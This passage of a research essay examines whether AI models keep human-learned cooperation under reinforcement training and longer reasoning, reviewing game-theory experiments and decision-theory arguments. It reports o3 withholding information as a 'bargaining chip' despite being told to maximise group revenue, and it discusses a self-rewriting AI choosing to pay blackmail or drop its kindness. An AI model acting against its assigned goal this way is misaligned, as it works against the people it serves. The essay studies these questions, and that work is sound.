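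In another question, the researchers told the model that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users and asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. Such a survey is about the closest thing to evidence that both sides share. It swayed the model less often after training, when CDT's share of the answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%. In one answer from before training, Kimi treated the survey as evidence for EDT. In another, from an earlier training run, it dismissed the forum's users as amateurs. Kimi sometimes disparaged them without any training too, so the researchers don't think it became generally more hostile to the forum.

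### Why the scoring favours defection

The arithmetic of the scoring explains why defection spread. Suppose a share *p* of the answers cooperate. A cooperator earns 1 against other cooperators and −1 against defectors, which averages 2*p* − 1. A defector earns 2 against cooperators and 0 against other defectors, which averages 2*p*. The average over the whole group is

*p*(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*)(2*p*) = *p*.

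Cooperators therefore score 1 − *p* below the average, and defectors score *p* above it. If 90% cooperate, cooperators get 0.8, defectors get 1.8 and the average is 0.9. Training then makes defection more common whenever *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, even though the group's average payoff falls as cooperation declines. Each answer would earn 1 if everyone cooperated, but earns 0 at the end of the process, when everyone defects.

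These figures ignore that an answer never plays against itself, which makes a small difference in a group of 16. With 15 cooperators and one defector, each cooperator gets about 0.87 and the defector gets 2. If all 16 cooperate, they get the same grade, so the training has nothing to reinforce. A model that never defected would therefore be safe from this kind of training. The researchers suggest using that as a defence, by training or instructing the model to work out which policy it would want all its instances to follow, and then follow it.

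The defence would be harder to use if a lone defector earned 4. The best policy for all the instances to share would then be to cooperate 75% of the time, and training could reinforce the remaining defections. The researchers suggest giving the model an external source of random numbers so that it can keep to the intended rate.

Kimi wrote out its reasoning before choosing, so the training also reinforced that reasoning. Arguments about identical copies tended to end in cooperation, and those about fixed opponents in defection. This may be why the change spread to questions about predictors. An inherited habit of cooperating would have been easier to remove without changing what the model says about decision theory.

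The researchers built a very simple environment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that so closely resemble a twin prisoner's dilemma. In more general training with several agents, the push towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though there may also be much more of this training. Further training might easily reverse the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of its size in commercial models, and they note that stronger models have so far favoured CDT less.

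The push towards defection has firmer theoretical support than its spread to abstract opinions. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the best. They proved that if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action taken under it is a best action given that the policy is in force. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner can't settle on always taking one box. Against a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to defect. Kimi's training didn't use a value-based method, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly,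 but the calculation above gives the same result.

Bell and colleagues also give a case where a model's starting point could decide what it learns. Two copies of the model get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable. Choosing *a* earns more only if the other copy chooses it more than a third of the time. A model whose human data made it choose *a* 20% of the time would probably learn to choose *b*, and one that started at 50% would learn to choose *a*. In a game like this, training can strengthen an inherited pattern that earns half as much as the alternative.

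### Other games and ordinary training

Training on selfish rewards can also destroy cooperation in repeated games, even though cooperating is often in an agent's own interest. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to maximise their own rewards against copies of themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the level of mutual defection and fell towards it. An agent that reasoned from selfish goals could have done better by reciprocating.

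In another of their games, two players divide coins. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Models trained against copies of themselves reported their hands honestly and then demanded all the coins. When Piche and colleagues trained one against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. The models were less honest when they had more to gain by lying, which fits the penalty formula, although that may not be the whole explanation.

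A different reward gave the opposite result. When each agent was rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, training produced cooperators that earned 49.9 per round with each other, compared with 27.5 for a pair of selfishly trained agents. But these cooperators were easy to exploit. Against selfish agents they earned 17.5, while the selfish agents earned 50.6. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating raises the summed payoff by 1, so under the penalty formula with β = 1, this reward would raise a model's cooperation from 90% to 96%.

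Piche and colleagues had more success with a method that accounts for how the other player learns. It mostly produced agents that cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, although 2 of 8 runs produced greedy agents. A selfish learner trained against one of these reciprocating agents learned to cooperate. The same selfish reward can therefore preserve or destroy cooperation, depending on the opponent.

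Ordinary post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, also changes how models play such games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models at successive stages of training by having copies of each model play each other for 200 rounds. On average across six games, every post-trained model cooperated less when it could see the last 40 rounds than when it could see only the last two. In symmetric games, post-trained models also reduced their cooperation more sharply than pretrained ones as the penalty for cooperating or the reward for defecting grew.

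*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pretrained models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The pretrained model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training favours behaviour people approve of over the bluffing and retaliation they actually engage in. In one-shot games, the post-trained models predicted people better, by about four to one, and their predictions were closer to standard game theory. These results are only indirect evidence of how the models themselves decide, because a model can predict behaviour it wouldn't copy. But they suggest that some human patterns fade well before a model is capable of serious reflection.

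### Whether the trained answer is correct

Kimi's move towards defection could still reflect better reasoning. Two copies of a model don't necessarily make the same choice, because each picks its words partly at random, but the early answer to the fairground prompt treated a match as practically certain. If Kimi knew that it cooperated exactly 60% of the time, its own choice would give it no further evidence about its copy's choice. The correlation gap would then be zero, and even EDT would recommend defecting.

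The researchers work out what EDT recommends when the model is unsure how often it cooperates. If it considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate of the rate to two thirds and defecting lowers it to one third. The gap of 1/3 is below the 1/2 that this game requires, so EDT recommends defecting. If the model knows that it either always cooperates or always defects, the gap is 1 and EDT recommends cooperating. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on how well the model knows its own habits. A functional reasoner that chooses one rate, *p*, for all its copies has an easier problem, because the average payoff is *p* and so the best rate is 100%.

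The scoring didn't check any of this reasoning. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that training of this kind favours causal decision theory because, once a model's policy is fixed, its actions are random and don't correlate with anything else in the environment. Only their causal effects then affect the reward. If developers gave both copies the same random draws, the copies would always act alike. Cooperators would earn 1 and defectors 0, so training would reinforce cooperation. According to the same commenter, a model that understood its situation could follow functional decision theory throughout, defecting in training, where its actions carry no evidence about the environment, and cooperating after deployment, where they do.

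Caspar Oesterheld (2019) analysed agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected value. Such an agent's choices depend on both the decision theory it uses to pursue a high score and the one the overseer uses to calculate that score. An overseer who used EDT to calculate expected value could give cooperation with a near-certain twin a higher score than defection. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies instead of single actions.

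Training also changed Kimi's opinions on problems where it gave no reason for the change. Defection scored higher in the games because the other answers stayed fixed while the scoring compared one choice with another. That reason doesn't apply to a predictor who anticipates what an agent will do, yet 7 of the 24 answers that moved to CDT were about predictors. Causal decision theorists would agree with those answers, but the training gave Kimi no better argument for them than it had at the start. So training can remove an inherited pattern without any reflection, and the reasoning that replaces it may not be correct.

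## What more reasoning does to cooperation in current models

Training can remove a model's habit of cooperating without the model ever examining that habit. A trained model can also reason for longer before it chooses, which gives it a chance to notice that a habit lowers its score. This is much less than the reflection that Soares and Yudkowsky describe, because the model's goals don't change, but it is the closest thing that researchers have tested across many models. Most studies compare ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

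### One-shot games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o, released in May 2024, play a one-shot public goods game. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes gets back 50 points and gives 50 to each of the others. Everyone ends up with 200 if all contribute and 100 if nobody does, but each player is 50 points better off keeping their points, whatever the others do. Each of the other three contributions is also worth 50 points to a player, so an agent that maximizes its expected payoff contributes only if its correlation gap with each of the others is above 1/3.

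GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away. When Li and Shirado made it write a set number of reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with 15. In another test, they let the model answer, told it to reflect on its response and consider the outcomes, and asked again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

GPT-4o's prompt contained no instruction to earn as many points as possible. The model wrote its own list of steps, and in a five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". According to the argument that learned habits wash out, an agent notices that a habit gets in the way of its goals. In this example, the goal seems to have first appeared during the reasoning.

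Li and Shirado also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers, with 100 trials of each game. Their prisoner's dilemma uses the same payoffs as before, except that each unit is worth 100 points and each player gets an extra 100 points.

| Less reasoning → more reasoning | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) → o1 (December 2024) | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
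| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (both December 2024) | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) → DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation falls in every row, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can rarely cooperate even without extended reasoning. Only the Claude row uses the same model for both conditions, and its drop is just four to six points. In the other rows, the two models may differ in training as well as in reasoning.

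Most of the ordinary models also cooperated far more than people do. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites a human average of about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-4o cooperated far more often than this, and o1 much less often. Li and Shirado suggest that GPT-4o's cooperation comes from training with human feedback, which emphasises cooperative behaviour. If so, some of the cooperation that reasoning removed was learned from feedback on how an assistant should behave rather than from how people actually play.

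### The same model with more and less thinking

In other comparisons of the same model with and without extra reasoning, cooperation fell little or not at all. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time both with and without extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it.

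The developer made a much larger difference. Anthropic's four most capable models in the study, released between September 2025 and February 2026, cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) did so 1.5% of the time. OpenAI's small models had become less cooperative, down from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini (July 2024), while Google's had become more cooperative, up from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025). These opposite trends suggest that growing capability is not enough by itself to reduce cooperation.

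These figures call for some caution because the strongest models played only against programmed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the cheaper models also played each other. This difference in testing could account for part of the gap between Anthropic's cheap and expensive models. It can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low score, since that model cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had just cooperated.

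Gemini 2.0 Flash also behaved very differently between studies, cooperating 8.3% of the time in Affonso's and 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. Li and Shirado asked the model once about giving points to a partner, while Affonso used option labels such as J and F over several rounds. Either difference might contribute to the gap, which is about as large as the biggest ones Li and Shirado found between ordinary and reasoning models.

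### Repeated games

In a repeated game, defecting can hurt even a selfish player, so it is less clear what effect more reasoning should have. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a public goods experiment that economists had run with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy had 20 tokens it could contribute. The copies could join a group without sanctions or a group whose members could spend one token to either take three tokens from another player or give another player one.

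Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the original experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini (September 2024) averaged 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time.

In the same study, however, OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) contributed more when it was set to reason harder. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the low reasoning setting to 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high, although the high figure comes from a single run. Its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. It also punished more, with the ratio of punishments to rewards rising from 0.22 to 0.88, which may explain the lower earnings. The human ratio was 1.66, so more reasoning made o3-mini more like people on this measure.

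de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared older ordinary models with newer reasoning models in a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds. The partner was a script, either generous (it rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection) or extortionate (it cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating while it came out ahead). The researchers also varied the partner's reputation and the expression on its computer-generated face. They had data from people who had played under the same conditions.

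The newer models didn't cooperate less overall. Their averages ranged from 52% to 57%, compared with 43% to 57% for the older ones. They did discriminate sharply, cooperating 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. The models differed most in the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate. Adding up the published counts for generous partners gives these rates of cooperation:

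| Developer | Older model | Newer reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.2 (December 2025): 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73% | Gemini 3 Flash: 61% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024): 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026): 100% |

People cooperated 52% of the time in the same situation. GPT-5.2 played exactly as a selfish, calculating player would, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite, though both had reasoned at length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done so because it values something besides its own points. Affonso suggests this explanation for similar behaviour in related Claude models, but adds that they may not tend to reason backwards from the last round.

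De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their newer models differ from the older ones not only in reasoning but also in training data, size and many other ways. The newer models also had to explain every choice, while the older ones explained theirs only in a small separate set of runs. A proper test would switch extended thinking on and off in one model. The newest models in any of these experiments date from early 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

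The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of seven models played four games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 model-game combinations, cooperation declined as the models saw more of the earlier rounds. GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025) cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two earlier rounds, and 21% of the time when it could see 80. The researchers think that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that a long record keeps both visible to the models. The decline was often smaller when the models didn't write out their reasoning. In *Coopshift*, a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, the decline averaged about 1 percentage point in pretrained models and 8 to 11 points after post-training.

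The same group then used reasoning to reverse the decline. They trained Mistral 7B (2023) on samples of reasoning about the public goods game, choosing reasoning that took later rounds into account. They didn't select by the final choice, but 98% of the samples ended in cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, three of which it hadn't been trained on. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models often calculated the payoff of a single turn and defected, but cooperated steadily with generous partners when the prompt stressed the long run.

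### Helping that costs nothing

In all these games, defecting brings at least a short-term gain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that gain. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for the information it needed, sharing what it had and submitting its tasks.

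Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) reached 79% of that number, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) 65%, and OpenAI's o3-mini 50%. The more capable o3 (April 2025) reached only 17%. Across the eight models tested, general capability was almost unrelated to the number of tasks completed (correlation 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

Yadav and colleagues tested whether a model was unable or unwilling to do the work by automating either the requests for information or the answers. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered all requests, but 15% when a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. It could evidently do the task, but it often failed to share. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A $1,000 bonus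 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, almost tripled its output.

The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withholds information is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its output fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when a program made the requests. If it were withholding information deliberately, it should have done so in the ordinary game too. Something about the automated requests may have disrupted its performance.

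o3's haggling looks more like a human bargaining routine than a policy derived from its goals. There was nothing to bargain over. o3 would have lost nothing by sharing information, and withholding it lowered the revenue o3 was supposed to maximise.

### Whether deliberation makes people selfish

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. In a public goods game with the same structure as Li and Shirado's, people who decided quickly contributed more than people who had to stop and think. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection makes them more selfish. If this is right, a model that defects after reasoning may be doing what people do when they deliberate.

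The human result is much less secure than the parallel suggests. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) tested how general it was in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, and later led a replication of the original experiment in many laboratories. The replication found no overall increase in cooperation under time pressure when all participants were included. Many people under time pressure miss the deadline, and excluding them makes the two groups hard to compare. If slower deciders tend to be less generous, excluding them only from the hurried group makes time pressure appear to increase generosity.

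Other experiments have found effects in both directions. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni tested 837 people and found that those who had to choose extremely quickly were significantly more selfish than those who had to wait. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* repeated an experiment that presented the game as a competition, and found that time pressure increased cooperation. *Is intuition really cooperative?* notes that none of 12 earlier studies by groups outside Rand's had found this effect, but its own experiment, designed to get more people to meet the deadline, did.

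We can't conclude much from the resemblance between GPT-4o and hurried people. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when it reasoned first, but time pressure doesn't reliably make people cooperate more. Thinking for a few extra seconds may also have little in common with generating 15 written steps, even though both are called "deliberation".

### Other human biases

Reasoning might affect other human patterns differently from cooperation. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six well-known human biases in seven models, with 30 short scenarios and 12,350 responses. The biases included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, and framing, in which people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean the human direction, the models averaged 0.16 for anchoring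 and −0.34 for framing, so framing affected them in the opposite direction from people.

In Kraishan's study, reasoning models were no less biased than similar ordinary models, and more thinking didn't reliably make any model less biased. The clearest evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, because Kraishan could switch its thinking off entirely. At its highest thinking setting, it used an average of 620 tokens (words or parts of words), and its biases stayed about the same size. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on a scenario, so Kraishan didn't test the effect of much longer reasoning.

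*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found that larger models were up to 39.5% less biased. This doesn't directly contradict Kraishan, because making a model larger is different from having it think for longer. It suggests that some human errors fade as models become more capable, even if thinking longer before a choice does little to remove them.

The cooperation results should be read with caution, because the reversed framing effect shows that a model can stop behaving like people without reasoning any better than they do. A model that gives different answers to two descriptions of the same options is making a mistake, whether its bias matches the human one or reverses it. Kraishan hypothesizes that training on human preferences has overcorrected the human bias.

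### Defection is in the training data too

A model that reasons and then defects may have worked out a policy from the payoffs, or it may have switched from following one group of humans to following another. Economics textbooks explain at length why a rational player defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and in the last round of a repeated one. Hofstadter's essays on superrationality argue for cooperating with players who reason as you do. Language models learn from both kinds of writing, and Kimi K2.6 mentioned superrationality by name before further training taught it to defect. If reasoning merely makes the textbooks more influential than stories about decent people, it has replaced one inherited pattern with another.

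Models first learn step-by-step reasoning from people. Pretraining exposes them to proofs, legal arguments and worked examples, and later training reinforces whichever styles of reasoning score well. Li and Shirado offer a more specific explanation for the selfishness. They trace some reasoning techniques to programs built to beat professional poker players, whose methods the programmers had studied. In poker, one player's gain is another's loss, and they suggest that reasoning models may have inherited this zero-sum outlook. This is speculative, but it would fit o3's references to bargaining chips.

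Some evidence suggests that defecting models use textbook arguments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the reasons that models gave for their choices. Models whose cooperation collapsed appealed to the *Nash equilibrium* 32 percentage points more often than models that became more cooperative. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. But a model's stated reasons may not drive its choice. The experiment with Mistral 7B is stronger evidence that they do, because training the model on a style of reasoning changed its choices in games it hadn't trained on.

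Agreement between models doesn't settle the question either. Affonso found that the 25 models played very similarly in games of coordination and strategic depth, and attributed this to the mathematics and logic in the text they were all trained on. The models might agree because the mathematics is correct, or because they were trained on much the same text. For games with well-understood solutions, both are probably true.

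A control experiment by de Melo and colleagues provides the best evidence that newer models do more than repeat a familiar conclusion. They changed only the payoffs, so that cooperating earned more whatever the partner did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were matching a partner who had defected. The newer ones cooperated every time. They still cooperated in every round but one when their thinking was turned down to the minimum, so training probably accounts for much of the improvement, rather than extra thought at the moment of choice. The newer models seem to have lost the older models' habit of copying their partners even when it earned them fewer points.

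### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Researchers could extend this control by varying the partner's description and the match rate separately. A prompt could describe the partner as either a near-copy of the model or a stranger, and also give a long record of how often the partner's choice has matched the other player's. A match rate of 55% gives a correlation gap of 0.1, and a rate of 95% gives a gap of 0.9. With the usual payoffs, an evidential reasoner should cooperate only if the gap is above 0.5.

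| Prompt | Repeats the textbook | Repeats Hofstadter | Calculates with EDT | Calculates with CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy, 55% match | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Stranger, 95% match | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Near-copy, payoffs that always favour cooperating | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The first two rows distinguish a model that recites Hofstadter's conclusion from one that calculates with EDT. Only the third row distinguishes a model that recites the textbook's conclusion from one that calculates with CDT, since both defect in the ordinary game. Researchers could then repeat the test with different amounts of reasoning and see which column the model moves towards. Inventing new stories for the games would help, so that the model couldn't recognise them from its training data.

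Even a model that passed this test might have inherited its method from people. In de Melo and colleagues' control game, GPT-5.2 worked out the answer for itself, but with a procedure it had learned from people. It explained that one option "strictly dominates" the other, which is what textbooks teach students to check.

To test where the method comes from, researchers would have to change what models learn from. They could pretrain one model on text without game theory, and another on text without Hofstadter's or anyone else's arguments for cooperating with similar reasoners. If the two models chose differently at first but their choices became more alike with longer reasoning, that would suggest they were working out the answer. If the difference stayed the same, each model would probably still be following the humans it had learned from.

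The experiment would be expensive, and filtering the text would be hard because arguments for looking after yourself also appear in business advice, novels and sports reports. The researchers would also have to vary the later training. Two models both trained to solve problems for reward might both defect because the same rewards had led them to, as happened with Kimi.

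## How an inherited pattern could survive reflection

If two models trained on different human texts still chose differently after long reasoning, something they had learned from people would have survived that reasoning. A superintelligence could also keep an inherited pattern, either because it examined the pattern and decided to keep it or because it judged the pattern by standards it also inherited. It might also have committed itself to the pattern before it could examine it properly.

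### Endorsing an inherited value

The reasoning in the titanium-cube example implies that a system that already values fairness for its own sake would refuse to remove that value. Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that training is more likely to leave a system with half-formed, conflicting values. A commenter replied that an agent that values altruism, and endorses valuing it, will try to resolve its other conflicts in ways that preserve its altruism. The commenter agreed with Soares about the earlier stage, when a system has picked up the value but doesn't yet endorse it, and thought that preserving the value through this stage is probably difficult.

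In Soares's camera example, a system is nice only when a smiling human is in front of it. If it reviews its motives when nobody is in view, its niceness is inactive, so nothing in the system counts against removing it. If it did the review while talking to someone, it might decide to keep its niceness and extend it to people it can't see. To survive, the value has to be active when the system decides what to change about itself, and the system's everyday kindness is weak evidence that it will be. Today's models also have views that depend on context. After its training in prisoner's dilemmas, Kimi K2.6 usually called cooperating with a twin irrational, but not when the question mentioned LessWrong.

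Another commenter asked what criterion the system would use to choose among the consistent sets of values it could end up with. The question also applies to Soares's other example, in which a system decides that game theory is right and removes its kindness. Game theory takes the players' payoffs as given. It implies that a player who cares only about itself should defect, and that one who gives the other's payoff more than half the weight of its own should cooperate. A system that gave up kindness because of game theory would be mistaking advice about how to pursue its goals for advice about which goals to have.

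Soares could reply that reflective agents do make such mistakes. He mentions people who read some philosophy and then commit themselves to religion or nihilism in ways that look misguided. A more capable system should make fewer of these mistakes, but it might not be able to undo one, because a system that had removed its kindness would no longer care about what it had lost.

The outcome also depends on exactly what the system values. A system that wants the world to contain as many kept promises as possible would break a promise to a human if that let it make and keep a thousand trivial promises to copies of itself. A system that refuses to break its own promises has no reason to do this. The two could behave identically in training if the opportunity never came up. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that flourishing people are almost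 surely not the best way to satisfy an AI system's "weird promise-related preferences". Their argument is more convincing for the system that wants to maximise kept promises than for the one that keeps its word.

Endorsement could also preserve cooperation without a useful correlation. If a system cares enough about people to cooperate with them whatever they do, the correlation gap is zero. A person who cared only about their own payoff would do better by defecting against such a system.

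### Standards for judging arguments

A system that examines its habits needs some way to tell good arguments from bad ones. One account of how to do this is *reflective equilibrium*, which Nelson Goodman described for rules of inference in the 1950s and John Rawls later named and applied to justice. A reasoner starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases. Where they conflict, it gives up whichever it is less willing to keep, and it continues until the principles and judgements all fit together.

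A system might start with the principle that if one act gives it a better result regardless of what the other player does, it should choose that act. It might also judge that two identical players shouldn't get 0 each when they could get 1 each, and that cooperating with a rock is pointless. The principle conflicts with the judgement about identical players. If the system drops that judgement, it arrives at causal decision theory. If it limits the principle to cases where the other player's choice doesn't depend on its own, it can keep both judgements.

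A system could consistently keep the inherited pattern or drop it after reflection. If it gives up whatever it is less sure of, the outcome depends on its initial confidence, which came from its training. Further arguments might change its mind, but to weigh them it would need a view on, for example, how much simplicity matters or whether a decision theory is better supported if its followers end up rich.

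The system can't avoid this by setting aside all its standards at once, because it would then have none left for choosing new ones. Lewis Carroll made a similar point in an 1895 dialogue in which Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument. The tortoise accepts the premises but asks for another one stating that the conclusion follows from them. When Achilles supplies it, the tortoise asks for one more, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and no further premise can make it do so. In a language model, the tendency to draw conclusions comes from training.

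Consistency alone can't show that a system started with good standards. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, from the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent using it to choose a decision theory would pick it again, because "Alphabetical" comes before "Causal" and "Logical", so reflection would never lead the agent to change its mind.

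Some inherited standards wouldn't make a system especially human, because any successful reasoner has to draw valid conclusions and learn from failed predictions. Human influence should last longest on questions that observation can't settle. If a system inherits a mistake about how to build bridges, a collapse will expose it. The dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that there is no comparable test of whether identical reasoners ought to cooperate.

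The standards that survive reflection need not favour cooperation. A system might have learned its standards for a good argument from economics textbooks, or from later training like Kimi's. Its starting point would stop mattering if careful reflection led every reasoner to the same answer, but decision theorists dispute this.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A system might also lock in some of its later choices before it has thought very far, and agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) have a reason to do so. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent expects to face the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor arrives, the agent would pay $100 for an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the visible $1,000 behind. If it unexpectedly got the chance after the predictor had filled the box, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant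 away. An agent that can rewrite its own code could make the same commitment without an assistant.

Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am. Decision theorists call the rewritten agent "Son of CDT". By rewriting itself, the agent can affect copies and predictions that other people base on its state after 7am, so it wants its new self to take those into account. It can't affect the ones based on its earlier state, so it wants its new self to ignore them. Arbital's contributors offer this account as their general understanding of what the agent would choose, without a proof.

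For example, suppose someone will copy an AI system at 8am, and the system will then play a standard prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If the system adopts the rule "cooperate with my copies" at 7am, the copy will have the rule too, and each will get 1. If it makes no change, both will defect and get nothing. Adopting the rule causes the copy to cooperate, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends it.

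At 9am the system plays against a woman who doesn't know it can rewrite itself. The system learned from text by people like her, and the two have made the same choice in 95% of similar games. Her character formed decades ago, so rewriting the system doesn't change how likely she is to cooperate. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating whatever she does, and the system rewrites itself to defect against her. An evidential reasoner would treat its own choice as evidence of hers, and would expect 0.9 from cooperating and 0.1 from defecting.

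Son of CDT would treat even an exact copy of itself made at 6am as it treats the woman, although that copy will rewrite itself in the same way at 7am. The cut-off is also permanent, because any agents Son of CDT later builds will treat the same moment as special, according to Arbital's *Son of CDT*.

An AI system is trained on human text before it can rewrite itself, so Son of CDT ignores any correlation that comes only from that training. It could still cooperate with people who respond to what it has become. Suppose the woman inspects the rewritten system at 8am, and cooperates with probability 0.8 if she finds a rule to cooperate with her and 0.2 if she doesn't. The rule is then worth 0.6 to the system, and leaving it out is worth 0.4. But this requires her to read the system well, which Soares and Yudkowsky think humans can't do.

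The cut-off can also cost the agent money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who studies a system's original source code to predict whether it will pay. A system that reliably refused would give him no reason to blackmail it. But a CDT agent regards his prediction as outside its control, so it will pay him, and so will any procedure it would adopt. It might even spend a lot of money to avoid a patch that would make it refuse.

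Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an FDT agent has no such reason to rewrite itself, at least in problems where only its behaviour affects the outcome. It would treat the copies from 6am and 8am alike.

### What an EDT agent would lock in

EDT agents also have reasons to restrict their successors, but in different ways. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each choose an agent to play for them. Each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can choose an agent that always defects or one that makes its own evidential calculation. She thinks that Bob is 50% likely to choose a calculating agent and that two calculating agents would almost certainly act alike.

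Alice's calculating agent would expect to gain −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 by cooperating and about nothing by defecting, so it would cooperate. But Alice thinks her choice of agent gives her no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do. As she sees it, cooperating would just cost her $1, so she picks the agent that always defects.

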